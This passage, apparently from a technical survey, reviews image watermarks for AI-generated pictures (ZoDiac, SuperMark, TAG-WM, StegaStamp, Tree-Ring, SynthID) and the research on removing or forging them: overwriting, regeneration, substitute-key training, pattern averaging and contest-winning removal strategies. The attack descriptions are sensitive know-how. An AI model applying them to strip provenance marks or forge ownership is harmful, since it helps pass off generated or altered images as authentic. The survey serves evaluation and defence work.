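Cropping was not among the ten attacks. *Low-Compute Watermark Removal via Dual-Domain Natural Projection* (2025) found that a crop removed ZoDiac's mark from 90% of pictures, compared with 27% for Tree-Ring. Heavy blur removed 72% of ZoDiac's marks and none of Tree-Ring's. ZoDiac's blending step may explain part of the gap, since it weakens the mark, while a Tree-Ring picture contains the mark at full strength. *WaterFlow* (2025), which proposes a faster rival, measured ZoDiac's average detection rates at 75% to 80% over twelve kinds of change. For three of the twelve, the rate was 50% or below on every dataset.

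Neither these edits nor the ten attacks in the original paper were designed specifically against ZoDiac, but the paper's appendix describes one attack that was. The attacker runs ZoDiac on a marked picture to write a second ring pattern over the first. The detector still found at least 99.2% of the original marks when the attacker lacked the owner's model or did not know where in the noise the rings were. It found only 10.6% when the attacker had the model and knew the location. The attacker did not need the key to do this.

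Zhang and colleagues conclude that owners must protect the model weights and the settings. However, ZoDiac's main attraction is that it runs on a ready-made model, whose weights anyone can download, and the paper publishes the standard settings. An owner who wants this protection therefore has to use different weights and settings. The tests also leave out attacks that follow gradients through the detector, like those used against DiffPure.

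Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) studied overwriting more broadly in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*. They put six watermarks on top of eight others and measured how often the first one's detector still found it, at a false positive rate of 1%. ZoDiac was one of the two most robust, and no second mark brought its detection rate below 50%. That seems to contradict the 10.6%. This may be because they drew the settings of each mark at random, so the second mark may often have missed the first.

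ZoDiac was also effective as an attack. Adding a ZoDiac mark to a Tree-Ring picture reduced Tree-Ring's detection rate to nearly zero, with much less visible damage than regeneration. A second mark complicates ownership claims even when the first survives. In the tests where the attacker had incomplete knowledge, the detector usually found both marks, and nothing in the picture shows which came first. An owner would need other evidence, such as a dated record of the original file.

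The ZoDiac paper does not test forgery. ZoDiac's detector checks for the same kind of rings as Tree-Ring's does and uses the same inversion, so attacks that copy Tree-Ring's mark from a single picture would probably work on ZoDiac too.

### SuperMark and ONRW

ZoDiac's mark carries no message, and each picture needs its own search. *SuperMark* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both limits. It shrinks the picture and then enlarges it again with a diffusion model built for that task. The model starts from noise to fill in the missing detail, and this noise carries a 32-bit message, as in Gaussian Shading. SuperMark then scales the result to the original size and blends the two pictures, using 60% of the original and 40% of the result. The owner reads the message by inverting the picture with the same model.

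On 500 MS-COCO photographs, SuperMark's PSNR was 32.5 decibels, about three higher than ZoDiac's. The detector read 99.46% of the bits correctly after ordinary edits, and 89.29% after regeneration, neural compression and editing by written instruction. Hu and colleagues call the second group adaptive attacks, but these are standard models that nobody adapted to SuperMark. To keep chance matches near one in a million, the detector has to require 29 of the 32 bits to match, slightly more than the average of 28.6 in pictures from the second group.

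To compare SuperMark directly with ZoDiac, Hu and colleagues replaced SuperMark's message with Tree-Ring's rings and used ZoDiac's published results. SuperMark's detection rate was 97.8% after rotation, compared with 53.8% for ZoDiac, and 95.2% after regeneration, compared with 98.8% for ZoDiac. But Hu and colleagues describe their threshold as a p-value below 0.9, which would flag most unmarked pictures. Unless they used ZoDiac's criterion and misstated it, these rates are of little use for comparing the two methods.

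*ONRW* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changes the goal of ZoDiac's search. It adjusts the noise until a separate, pretrained network can read a 48-bit message directly from the finished picture, so detection needs no inversion. During the search, it applies simulated crops, rotations and compression, and it confines the mark mostly to the main objects, which people are less likely to crop out or paint over. Marking a picture takes about a minute.

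Averaged over unedited pictures and twelve edits, the network read 96% of the bits correctly on MS-COCO and 95% on ImageNet. Rotation by 90 degrees, which ZoDiac handles poorly, left 94% correct on MS-COCO. Strong neural compression left 61% correct, or about 29 of 48 bits. If the bits from unmarked pictures are random, one such picture in ten would match that well by chance. The PSNR was only about 27 decibels, mostly because the diffusion model cannot reproduce the picture exactly even without a mark.

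Ding and colleagues did not compare ONRW with ZoDiac or test an attack designed against ONRW. Such an attack may be easier than one against ZoDiac, because the network that reads ONRW's message is a well-known public design and runs in a single pass.

### Origin and integrity

These three methods can support a claim that a picture derives from one a certain person marked, but not that it has remained unchanged since. Suppose a news photographer marks a picture of a demonstration and a forger paints a weapon into someone's hand. The change affects a small area and leaves the long waves mostly intact, so ZoDiac would probably still find the mark. The altered picture would then appear to have the photographer's backing. Greater robustness makes this problem worse because the mark survives larger alterations.

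A fragile mark reveals such changes but also breaks when a website recompresses the file. Semi-fragile marks are meant to survive routine processing but break when someone manipulates the content. *DeepForgeSeal* (2025), which proposes a semi-fragile mark against deepfakes, notes that most earlier semi-fragile marks work on the pixels and are rarely trained against sophisticated attacks.

A tamper-locating mark also shows where the picture has changed. EditGuard (2024), a well-known example that works on existing pictures, embeds a robust mark that identifies the owner and a second mark, a known pattern spread over the whole picture. The detector looks for places where the pattern no longer matches. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) argues that using two marks can reduce image quality and that finding the pattern does not guarantee that the owner's mark is present. Its method uses a single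 mark and checks at each pixel whether the mark is present.

### TAG-WM: two marks in one array of noise

*TAG-WM* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-mark design to diffusion models. It writes both marks into the starting noise, so it works only on generated pictures and cannot replace EditGuard for photographs.

Each noise value carries two bits. As in Gaussian Shading, the sign carries one bit of an encrypted 256-bit message that identifies the owner. The size carries one bit of the locating pattern, which is 1 if the value lies between −0.67 and 0.67 and 0 otherwise. For example, a value of 0.84 carries a message bit of 1 and a pattern bit of 0. Half of all normally distributed noise values fall inside that range, so random bits leave the distribution unchanged.

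Inversion roughly preserves position, so a change in one corner of the picture mostly affects the noise in that corner. The detector misreads 14.5% of the pattern bits in untouched areas, because inversion is inexact, and about half in repainted areas, where the bits are random. A block of 8 by 8 pixels holds only four pattern bits, too few to tell whether someone has repainted it. An area of 32 by 32 pixels holds 64, of which about 9 should be wrong if it is untouched and about 32 if it is repainted. A small network turns the map of errors into an outline of the altered area, which the detector then leaves out of the vote on the owner's message.

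Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and used four inpainting models, which fill in a chosen area, to repaint 30% to 70% of each picture. They scored the overlap between the predicted and the actual repainted area, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In some tests they also degraded the altered picture once, for example with compression, blur or noise.

| | TAG-WM | EditGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, altered only | 0.973–0.978 | 0.984–0.985 |
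| Overlap, altered and degraded | 0.937–0.943 | 0.760–0.768 |
| Traced to the right user, altered only | 98.7–99.1% | 42.8–48.5% |
| Traced to the right user, altered and degraded | 90.7–91.4% | 12.9–13.9% |

TAG-WM keeps working after everyday processing, as a semi-fragile mark must, but the repainted areas in its tests were very large. A forger who changes a face or a number plate alters far less, and a few dozen pattern bits may not reveal the change. *Dual-Guard* (2026), a newer diffusion watermark with the same two purposes, had this difficulty with added text. It detected 99.3% of the altered pictures but located only 47% of the affected blocks, because the model's encoder smooths away thin strokes.

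Someone attacking a tamper-locating mark wants to change the picture without disturbing the pattern, and the TAG-WM tests include no such attacker. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial changes to the whole picture could defeat the method, and that using a fixed seed for the pattern may be a weakness. A fixed seed gives every picture the same pattern. An attacker who collects many pictures could estimate the pattern from the average size of the noise at each position, much as with a reused Gaussian Shading key, and try to restore it in a repainted area.

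Many newer editing tools regenerate the whole picture when a user asks for one small change, which causes trouble even without an attacker. According to *ReliaGuard* (2026), the resulting slight changes to the background make the edit much harder to locate. The locating pattern may then fail everywhere, which shows that someone processed the picture but not what they changed.

### When robust training makes forgery easier

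Robustness can also make a watermark less reliable as evidence of a picture's origin. Zhang, Dong and colleagues showed this in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (May 2026) by studying StegaStamp and HiDDeN, two older watermarks in which one network adds a message to an existing picture and another reads it. Developers make such watermarks robust by distorting the marked pictures during training. The first network learns to put more of the message into the faint layer it adds, and the second learns to read the message even when the picture is distorted.

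Both changes help a forger. The forger filters someone else's watermarked picture to estimate the added layer, then adds that layer to an unrelated picture. This requires neither knowledge of the message nor access to the detector. With 30 pictures from the same user, forgeries of StegaStamp on MS-COCO matched 66.5% of the 100 message bits when the networks had trained without distortions, and 99.0% when they had trained with them. A detector that requires 75 matching bits, enough to keep chance matches below one in a million, would reject a typical forgery in the first case and accept it in the second. With only one picture from the user, forgeries matched 95.4% of the bits.

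The effect varied between systems. On a set of celebrity faces, StegaStamp forgeries matched 84.8% of the bits even without robust training. For HiDDeN on MS-COCO, robust training raised the match only from 54.5% to 55.9% with 30 pictures, and from 53.3% to 62.9% with one, so a strict detector would still reject most forgeries. *Robust Watermarks Leak* (2025) had earlier used a similar leak to remove and forge watermarks.

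As a remedy, Zhang, Dong and colleagues penalise during training any part of the message that can be read from the added layer alone. This reduced the match for StegaStamp forgeries on MS-COCO from 99.0% to 94.9%, still far above any sensible threshold. They did not test diffusion-based marks. ZoDiac involves no such training, but an owner who uses one key writes the same rings into every picture, and averaging pictures has already exposed Tree-Ring's rings.

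## Tests across many watermarks: WAVES and the NeurIPS removal contest

Most of the results so far come from a watermark's own designers or from attacks on one or two schemes. Other researchers have looked for results that hold for many watermarks, either by proof or by running the same attacks on several schemes. Nearly all of this work concerns removal. The proofs show that enough regeneration removes any mark that changes a picture only slightly. In the tests, marks that the proofs do not cover have also failed, especially against attackers who knew the method.

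### A proof for faint marks

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied regeneration, the operation DiffPure uses to clean attacked images. The attacker has access to watermarked images but does not know the watermarking method or the key, and cannot query the detector. The attack encodes the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each encoded value, and uses a generative model to rebuild the image from the noisy values.

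The theorem assumes that the mark changes the picture by an L2 distance of at most Δ, and that encoding multiplies this distance by at most L. Any detector with a false positive rate of f then misses at least this share of the marked pictures:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − LΔ/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Once the attacker has added the noise, the marked and unmarked versions of a picture correspond to two bell curves whose centres are at most LΔ/σ standard deviations apart. No test can separate them better than their overlap allows, and rebuilding the picture cannot help, because the model has only the noisy version to work from. The limit applies even to a detector that has the key and the original picture. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can find at most 9% of the marks if the curves are one standard deviation apart, 37% if they are two apart and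 95% if they are four apart. (The printed proof divides by σ² where the theorem divides by σ. This looks like a slip, because rescaling the noise to unit size divides distances by σ.)

A companion theorem on quality shows that if the model can restore a noisy copy of the unmarked picture to within some distance of the original, it can do the same for the marked picture, with a somewhat higher chance of failure.

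The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because Δ adds up the change over the whole picture while σ is the noise in a single value. A mark with a PSNR of 40 decibels is practically invisible, but in a 512 by 512 colour picture with values from 0 to 1, its Δ is about 9. Noise of that size in every value would destroy the picture, so the theorem is useful only if encoding greatly shrinks the mark. Even at the strongest noise that Zhao and colleagues tested, the encoder would have to shrink this mark about 16-fold to bring the curves within one standard deviation.

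Zhao and colleagues report that encoders shrink existing marks substantially, but doubt that a general limit on L would be useful in practice, because encoders are neural networks and have adversarial examples. A designer could shape a mark like an adversarial perturbation, so that the encoder preserves or even enlarges it.

Their experiments are therefore better evidence about realistic noise levels. They tested four watermarks that are added to finished pictures, using 500 photographs and 500 generated images. Regeneration removed more than 99% of the marks for three of the four. The fourth, StegaStamp, was removed only by a diffusion model with a lot of added noise. StegaStamp changes pictures about four times as much as the others, so its greater resistance fits the theory.

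### How the message fades

*Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (2025) describes the same effect in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The model that rebuilds the picture has no access to the message, so it cannot restore what the noise has destroyed. As the attacker adds more noise, the model comes closer to generating a new picture, and the information about the message falls towards zero.

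*When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) adds a rate. If d² is the average squared distance between versions of a picture that carry different messages, the information left after noising is at most proportional to

d² · ā / (1 − ā)

where ā is again the proportion that sets the mix of image and noise. Going from ā = 0.9 to ā = 0.1 lowers this limit 81-fold. The expression is essentially the square of the ratio in Zhao and colleagues' theorem, so the two results describe the same contest between the size of the mark and the size of the noise. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar limit to show that, with enough noise, every decoder must fail to recover the full message. A detector that only has to recognise the mark needs less information and may last longer.

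These limits do not show that the picture stays usable. Zhao and colleagues point out that enough noise to erase all information about the mark also erases all information about the picture. In practice, the attacker has to use less noise than that, and the theory does not guarantee that every mark can be removed while keeping the picture usable. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) also notes that a model trained so closely that it reproduced every detail of its input might keep the watermark.

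The theorem does not show that marks in the starting noise can be removed, because these marks are not faint. A Tree-Ring picture typically differs from its unmarked counterpart by about 17% of the pixel range, which gives a Δ of about 150, or 17 times that of the 40-decibel mark. With a Δ that large, the formula does not rule out almost perfect detection. This does not prove that the mark survives an attack.

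Tree-Ring did survive in Zhao and colleagues' own test. After each kind of regeneration, the detector still found at least 99.4% of the marks at a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers suggested that designers turn to "semantic" watermarks like Tree-Ring, which change what the picture looks like while keeping its general content.

### *Watermarks in the Sand*

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) make a broader argument that would also apply to semantic marks. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without a significant loss of quality, and they argue that no watermark for generated content can be strong. Their attacker is free to change the picture, since someone who asked a generator for a picture of a beach may be satisfied with any equally good, unmarked picture of a beach.

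The argument rests on two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge quality, meaning how well a picture answers the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A series of such changes can lead from any good picture to any other, and the process forgets its starting point reasonably fast.

The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the picture is still at least as good as the original, and repeats. After enough steps, the picture no longer depends on the original, and therefore no longer depends on the key. The detector then flags it at the false positive rate f, as it would any unrelated picture. If reaching this point takes T accepted changes and each change preserves quality with probability p, the attacker needs roughly T/p attempts.

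In the simple form of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with a probability of about (1 − f)/2, where f is the detector's false positive rate. If f is 10%, the success rate is about 45%. The factor of one half arises because this version assumes good mixing only among outputs of at least median quality. Extending the assumption to nearly all outputs brings the success rate close to 1 − f.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption with the rule of thumb that checking work is easier than producing it. A model that can generate good pictures should also be able to recognise them, and this should become easier as models improve. They defend the second by arguing that watermarking itself requires many good answers to the same prompt, since the generator has to choose marked ones among them.

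Zhang and colleagues tested the attack mainly on text, with a small trial on images. A weaker diffusion model repeatedly repainted small patches, and a model trained on people's preferences rejected changes that made the picture worse. For a classic watermark used with Stable Diffusion, the average p-value rose from 0.00002 to 0.21. For Stable Signature, which trains the mark into the generator's decoder, it rose from 0.000006 to 0.06. GPT-4 rated the quality slightly lower in both cases. They call these results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the generators it was used against. Neither mark is in the starting noise, so the trial did not test the kind of watermark for which the argument matters most.

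Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) dispute both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, using experiments on text. After up to 1,000 random edits, language models could still tell which of two starting texts an edited text came from in all 4,555 tests, so the edits had not removed all trace of the starting text. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77.4% on a measure of agreement with people, and its mistakes add up over a long series of edits. The attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average, but only 10.5% of the time after people rejected the texts that had become worse.

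They also doubt that small steps can connect all good outputs. Turning one good story into a completely different one, a few words at a time, may require passing through versions that make no sense. The same could be true of pictures, since one partway through changing from a beach to a mountain might look wrong.

The evidence against fast mixing is strong, but an attacker may not need fast mixing, because a text can keep signs of its origin long after the watermark is gone. In the most successful combination, paraphrasing one sentence at a time removed one watermark from 74.7% of texts, or 48.6% after human review, even though those texts could still be traced to their starting points. It is unclear how far these figures apply to images, where a diffusion model can change every pixel at once and still produce a convincing picture.

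For images, a more practical limit is that the attacker often wants to keep a particular picture. Someone who wants to pass off a generated photograph of a politician as real cannot use just any good picture. The theorem does not guarantee that the watermark can be removed from that photograph without changing its content.

### How WAVES scores an attack

Proofs about ideal attackers leave open how existing marks fare against attacks that people can actually run. An, Ding, Rabbani and colleagues (2024), in *WAVES*, built a benchmark to compare them under the same conditions. It contains 26 attacks from three families:

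- Distortions are ordinary edits such as rotation, cropping, blur and JPEG compression, alone or combined.
- Regeneration passes the picture through a diffusion model or another generative network, once or several times.
- Adversarial attacks search for a small perturbation that misleads the detector. The attacker has no access to the real detector and works on a public image encoder or a home-made substitute detector instead.

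The three watermarks tested represent three ways of marking a picture. StegaStamp adds the mark to a finished picture, Stable Signature builds it into the generator's decoder, and Tree-Ring puts it in the starting noise. The test pictures come from three collections, with 5,000 from each.

*WAVES* measures detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times stricter than the 1% common in earlier tests. It measures damage by combining eight scores, including PSNR, LPIPS and FID. These have different units, so An and colleagues rescale each one so that a tenth of all attacked pictures fall below 0.1 and nine-tenths fall below 0.9. They then plot detection against damage at several attack strengths. An attack ranks highly if it lowers detection to 95%, and then to 70%, with little damage to the picture.

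The table shows the share of marks detected, averaged over the strengths tested, and the average damage to Tree-Ring pictures.

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% | 0.28 |
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 0.65 |
| Crop and enlarge | 33.2% | 99.5% | 54.0% | 0.46 |
| Blur | 56.3% | 0.0% | 41.4% | 1.22 |
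| Regeneration, once | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0.32 |
| Regeneration, four times | 44.3% | 0.0% | 90.9% | 0.47 |
| Adversarial, generator's own encoder | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Adversarial, substitute detector | 49.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.15 |

An and colleagues are generous in describing all three marks as relatively robust against distortions, since rotation alone hid well over half of the Tree-Ring and StegaStamp marks on average. These averages also depend on which attack strengths the benchmark includes, so small differences between rows mean little.

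### What WAVES found for Tree-Ring

The regeneration result differs from that of Zhao and colleagues, who found Tree-Ring almost unaffected. A single pass through a diffusion model reduced average detection to 61.2%. Part of the gap probably comes from the stricter false positive rate, because a weakened mark can pass a threshold of 1% and fail one of 0.1%. The two studies also used different ranges of regeneration strength. Neither result is wrong, because robustness against regeneration depends on the threshold and the amount of noise.

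Adversarial attacks did less damage to the picture. The Tree-Ring detector first encodes the picture with the generator's encoder, which is public in Stable Diffusion. An attacker with the same encoder can look for a faint perturbation that greatly changes the encoded picture. In the worst case, detection fell almost to zero. When the attacker used a different encoder, average detection stayed between 88.8% and 95.3%. An and colleagues therefore advise against using public encoders in watermarked generators, and note that DALL·E 3, then OpenAI's image generator, used one.

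How well a substitute detector worked depended on its training pictures. When An and colleagues trained one on marked and unmarked pictures from the same generator, attacks on it carried over to the real Tree-Ring detector. They consider this setup unrealistic because a commercial service would mark everything it produces. Training on marked pictures and real photographs failed completely, probably because the substitute learned to tell generated pictures from photographs instead of detecting the mark. But training on marked pictures from two users with different keys worked about as well as the first setup, and any service that gives each user a key would supply such pictures.

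The same method could not forge a mark. An and colleagues found that its perturbations disturbed the whole encoded picture, which is enough to hide Tree-Ring's rings but not to add them. Later forgeries from a single marked picture succeeded because they copied its starting noise, so the failure in *WAVES* was due more to the attack than to Tree-Ring.

StegaStamp was the most robust of the three watermarks tested. Its developers trained it on distorted images so that people could read the mark from a photo of a printed image. However, none of the attackers in *WAVES* knew which watermark they faced, and An and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew could do better.

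### Attacks trained on substitute keys

Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) had already tested that case in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*. Their attacker knows the watermarking method but not the key or the message, never queries the detector, and has an older, weaker generator than the provider's. This is the clearest adaptive test of several watermarks at once, because the mark is protected only by the secret it was designed to rely on.

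The attacker generates a substitute key with the published method, marks pictures with it, and trains an attack that defeats the substitute detector. If the detector has no usable gradient, the attacker first trains a neural network to imitate it, much as BPDA replaces a step without one. The attacker then applies the trained attack to pictures marked with the provider's real key. In principle, the attacker should train against many possible keys, as EOT averages over many random draws, but Lukas and colleagues found that a single substitute key was enough.

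They used two kinds of attack. One adds a perturbation within a fixed size limit. The other passes the picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, trained to remove the watermark. The table shows the results of the more effective attack on each watermark, averaged over three secret keys, with detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | Best attack | Marks still detected | LPIPS |
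|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Perturbation, 2/255 | 5.2% | 0.032 |
| WDM | Autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.056 |
| DWT | Autoencoder | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| DWT-SVD | Autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.075 |
| RivaGAN | Autoencoder | 6.3% | 0.073 |

Removing Tree-Ring took the least visible change of the five watermarks, with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of what is usual for attacks on classifiers. Lukas and colleagues also tried ordinary edits for comparison, but these did not remove the watermarks at acceptable image quality. The autoencoder failed against every watermark except DWT until they trained it on the substitute key, so its success against the others depended on knowing the watermarking method. Preparing an attack took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

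If an attack trained on one key works on another, the key can't be adding much protection. Lukas and colleagues see this as a design flaw, and the differences between schemes support their view. Perturbations of up to 10/255 did not remove WDM or RivaGAN, which they attribute to greater randomness in those schemes' keys. The autoencoder still removed both marks.

The provider used Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the attacker used version 1.1. These models differ in quality but belong to the same family, so the test does not show how well the attack would work against an unrelated generator. WDM normally involves retraining the generator, but this was too expensive, so Lukas and colleagues added its watermark to finished images instead. The study also predates Gaussian Shading and PRC, whose keys randomise the starting noise far more thoroughly than Tree-Ring's.

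### The contest at NeurIPS

Erasing the Invisible (2024) was a public contest based on *WAVES*, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference with a prize pool of $7,000. Entrants received 300 marked pictures in each of two tracks and had to remove the marks without spoiling the pictures. In the black-box track, they knew nothing about the watermarks. In the "beige-box" track, they knew the watermarking methods but not their settings or the generator. Half of the beige-box pictures carried a modified StegaStamp mark, and the other half carried a variant of Tree-Ring.

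The organisers measured detection at a false positive rate of 0.1% and combined several quality measures into a damage score. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) report the final results in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*. Their team, which included Lukas, won both tracks.

| Place | Black-box: still detected | Black-box: damage | Beige-box: still detected | Beige-box: damage |
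|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.3% | 0.136 | 3.7% | 0.153 |
| Second | 6.3% | 0.158 | 5.0% | 0.176 |
| Third | 8.7% | 0.177 | 12.7% | 0.222 |

The winners therefore removed 95.7% of the marks in the black-box track, leaving about 13 of 300 pictures marked, and 96.3% in the beige-box track, leaving about 11. The five best teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of pictures on average, according to the organisers' account, *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025).

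The contest may understate how many marks attackers could remove. The published totals equal the square root of the sum of the squared detection and damage scores, so at these levels a team gained more by improving the pictures than by removing the last few marks. In the beige-box track, an earlier version of the winners' attack left 2.3% of marks detectable but had a damage score of 0.192, and they accepted a slightly higher detection rate to reduce the damage.

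Shamshad and colleagues attacked StegaStamp by training a network on pictures they had marked themselves, the same principle as the substitute-key attack. For the Tree-Ring variant, a simple geometric change was enough, with no training. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), which describes the fifth-placed entry among 65 participants, reports that it removed the watermark from all 150 of its test pictures, the same number as in the StegaStamp half of the beige-box track. In *WAVES*, more than 90% of StegaStamp's marks had survived regeneration, but StegaStamp was not robust to attacks designed specifically against it.

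Hiding the method gave little protection either, because attackers could learn something about it from the marked pictures alone. In the black-box track, the winners sorted the pictures by traces the watermarks had left, such as circular patterns in the Fourier transform, and attacked each group differently.

Entrants could submit their pictures for scoring up to five times a day in each track, an advantage that a real attacker may lack. That is far too few queries to map a decision boundary, but enough to compare several approaches and keep the best. A company could deny attackers this feedback by never letting outsiders test pictures, but then the public could not use its detector.

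### Newer attacks and the traces they leave

Two papers from 2026 extend these results to more schemes. Across eight multi-bit watermarks, *MarkNull* (2026) reduced the share of message bits read correctly to an average of 53.14%, where guessing would give 50%. It also cut Tree-Ring detection from 100% to 43%. *DRIFT* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% against nine watermarks without access to any secret key.

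An attack that removes a watermark may still leave signs of the removal. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an attacker who wants to pass off a generated picture as ordinary has to hide those signs too. It examines six recent attacks that use four strategies. For each attack, a detector trained to recognise that attack's output caught at least 99% of the treated pictures, with a target false positive rate of 1%. In a separate check of 750 pictures from five attacks, only one picture had lost its mark while also staying within the limit on visible damage and escaping the forensic detector.

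This is the most encouraging recent result for watermark owners, but it requires a separate detector for each attack, and an owner rarely knows which attack to expect. A false positive rate of 1% is also too high for routine checks. The method is better suited to a dispute over one picture, where someone already has reason to suspect a particular tool.

Even then, a trace shows only how someone processed the picture. Many people sharpen, enlarge or clean up their own photographs with AI tools, some of which work much like regeneration. *RemTraceNet* (2026), a second study of such traces, did not test whether its detector can distinguish malicious removal from every kind of harmless editing. The detector also cannot recover the lost message, so it may support a suspicion that a picture once had a watermark but cannot show whose it was.

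Attackers can also adapt. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* proves that, under idealised assumptions, removal can leave no trace. The attacker would have to keep the picture's content and redraw all other detail exactly as it would occur in an unmarked picture. No tested attack came close, but better image models would make traceless removal easier. A forensic detector is also a classifier, so an attacker can try to fool it, as with the early detectors of adversarial examples.

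Sometimes the watermark's own detector can pick up the trace left by a removal attack. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) applied the removal attack of Müller and colleagues to Gaussian Shading, ROBIN, RingID and ZoDiac. The AUC fell below 0.1, and the paper concludes that the attack makes these watermarks ineffective. But, as with Tree-Ring, an AUC far below 0.5 means that the attacked pictures match the watermark unusually poorly, so a detector that also flagged such poor matches could recognise most of them. An attacker who knew this could stop earlier, when the match looks random.

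### What old tests reveal about new schemes

The same 2026 paper proposes a new watermark and reports that it resists the removal and forgery attacks that defeated the older ones. That test is necessary, but the attacks were published before the new scheme, so they weren't designed to break it. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had mostly passed similar tests. Among watermarks, the closest parallel is StegaStamp, which did well in *WAVES* but then failed badly in the contest.

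Failures carry over to new schemes more reliably than successes. A new watermark that uses the same public encoder as Tree-Ring is probably also vulnerable to attacks on that encoder, unless its designers show otherwise. Zhao and colleagues' theorem applies to any future mark that is faint enough, whatever method produces it. It does not cover marks that change the picture substantially. The only evidence against those is the conditional argument in *Watermarks in the Sand* and the record of past attacks.

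Lukas and colleagues recommend that designers train attacks against substitute keys of their own scheme before calling it robust. Outsiders can run this test only if the method is public. The researchers accept that keeping the method secret shuts out this kind of attacker, but only until somebody leaks the method or works it out. Until then, the lack of a published break is weak evidence of robustness, because the people best placed to find one have not been able to run the test.

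## SynthID: an image watermark in everyday use

SynthID is the invisible watermark that Google adds to the images its AI tools generate. Google keeps most of the system private, so outsiders cannot run the substitute-key test that Lukas and colleagues recommend. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described the design and the attacks they prepared for in *SynthID-Image*. The paper gives detailed results for ordinary editing but none for deliberate attacks.

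### A mark added to the finished picture

SynthID adds its mark to the finished picture rather than to the starting noise. One neural network, the encoder, takes the picture and returns a nearly identical one that contains the mark. A second network, the decoder, checks a picture for the mark. StegaStamp has the same general design, which works with any image generator, diffusion-based or not.

In simplified form, training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that

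minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ D

Here x is a picture, τ a randomly chosen edit such as a crop, and ℓ a penalty for a wrong answer. The visible difference d between the original and the marked picture must stay below a limit D. A higher limit would make the mark more robust but easier to see.

Google made this choice mainly because it wants one watermark for all its present and future models. A mark in the starting noise is tied to a particular generator, so Google might need a separate detector for each model and version. Speed also matters. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to check pictures far more often than generators mark them, and detectors like Tree-Ring's have to invert every picture they check. One-step methods such as OSI have since made inversion much faster, so the speed argument is weaker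 than it was in 2025.

Adding the mark last also makes quality easier to judge, because the developers can compare the same picture with and without it. They showed each other such pairs and aimed for a mark so faint that they could pick out the marked picture only about half the time, no better than guessing.

The drawback is that the encoder alters every picture slightly. Zhao and colleagues' theorem also applies to such a faint mark, so enough regeneration must remove it, though the picture may no longer be usable.

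### What the detector calculates

SynthID's decoder produces a score for the presence of a watermark and separately reads a message, which can identify the generator or company that made the image. Detection does not require the message, unlike in Gaussian Shading. SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, carries a 136-bit message.

To interpret the score, Gowal and colleagues compare it with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked:

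p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high, p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. This calculation assumes that the unmarked pictures resemble the ones people will check. Unlike Tree-Ring's, it does not assume a bell curve, and it does not treat the bits as fair coin tosses. With n unmarked pictures, p can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of one in a million requires at least 999,999 of them.

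A similar comparison with marked pictures shows whether the score would be unusually low for a marked picture. The detector can use both comparisons to give a third answer, that it is uncertain whether the picture is marked.

### Results under ordinary editing

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit, including rotation, compression, filters and text overlays. They set the false positive rate to 0.1% and averaged the results over the strongest version of each edit. The table compares SynthID-O with StegaStamp and Meta's WAM watermark. The StegaStamp figures are approximate.

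| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | 72.5% |
| All 30, strongest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% | 66.7% |
| Geometric changes, strongest setting | 99.97% | 76.04% | 15.6% |
| Several edits combined, strongest setting | 98.06% | 55.96% | 27.5% |

SynthID-O was also the least visible of the eight watermark versions compared. For each version, people looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures, giving 10,000 ratings in total. StegaStamp caused the most visible flaws.

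These are excellent results, although Google chose the edits while developing SynthID, which gives SynthID an advantage. The message was less robust than detection. After the strongest combined edits, the decoder read 89.46% of the 136 bits correctly, so about 14 were wrong. A company that wants to trace pictures after such edits would have to use some of the bits for error correction.

None of the 30 edits was designed to defeat the watermark, so good results on them are weak evidence that it would resist an attack that was. StegaStamp, for example, scored well in *WAVES* but later failed in the NeurIPS contest.

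### The attackers Google prepared for

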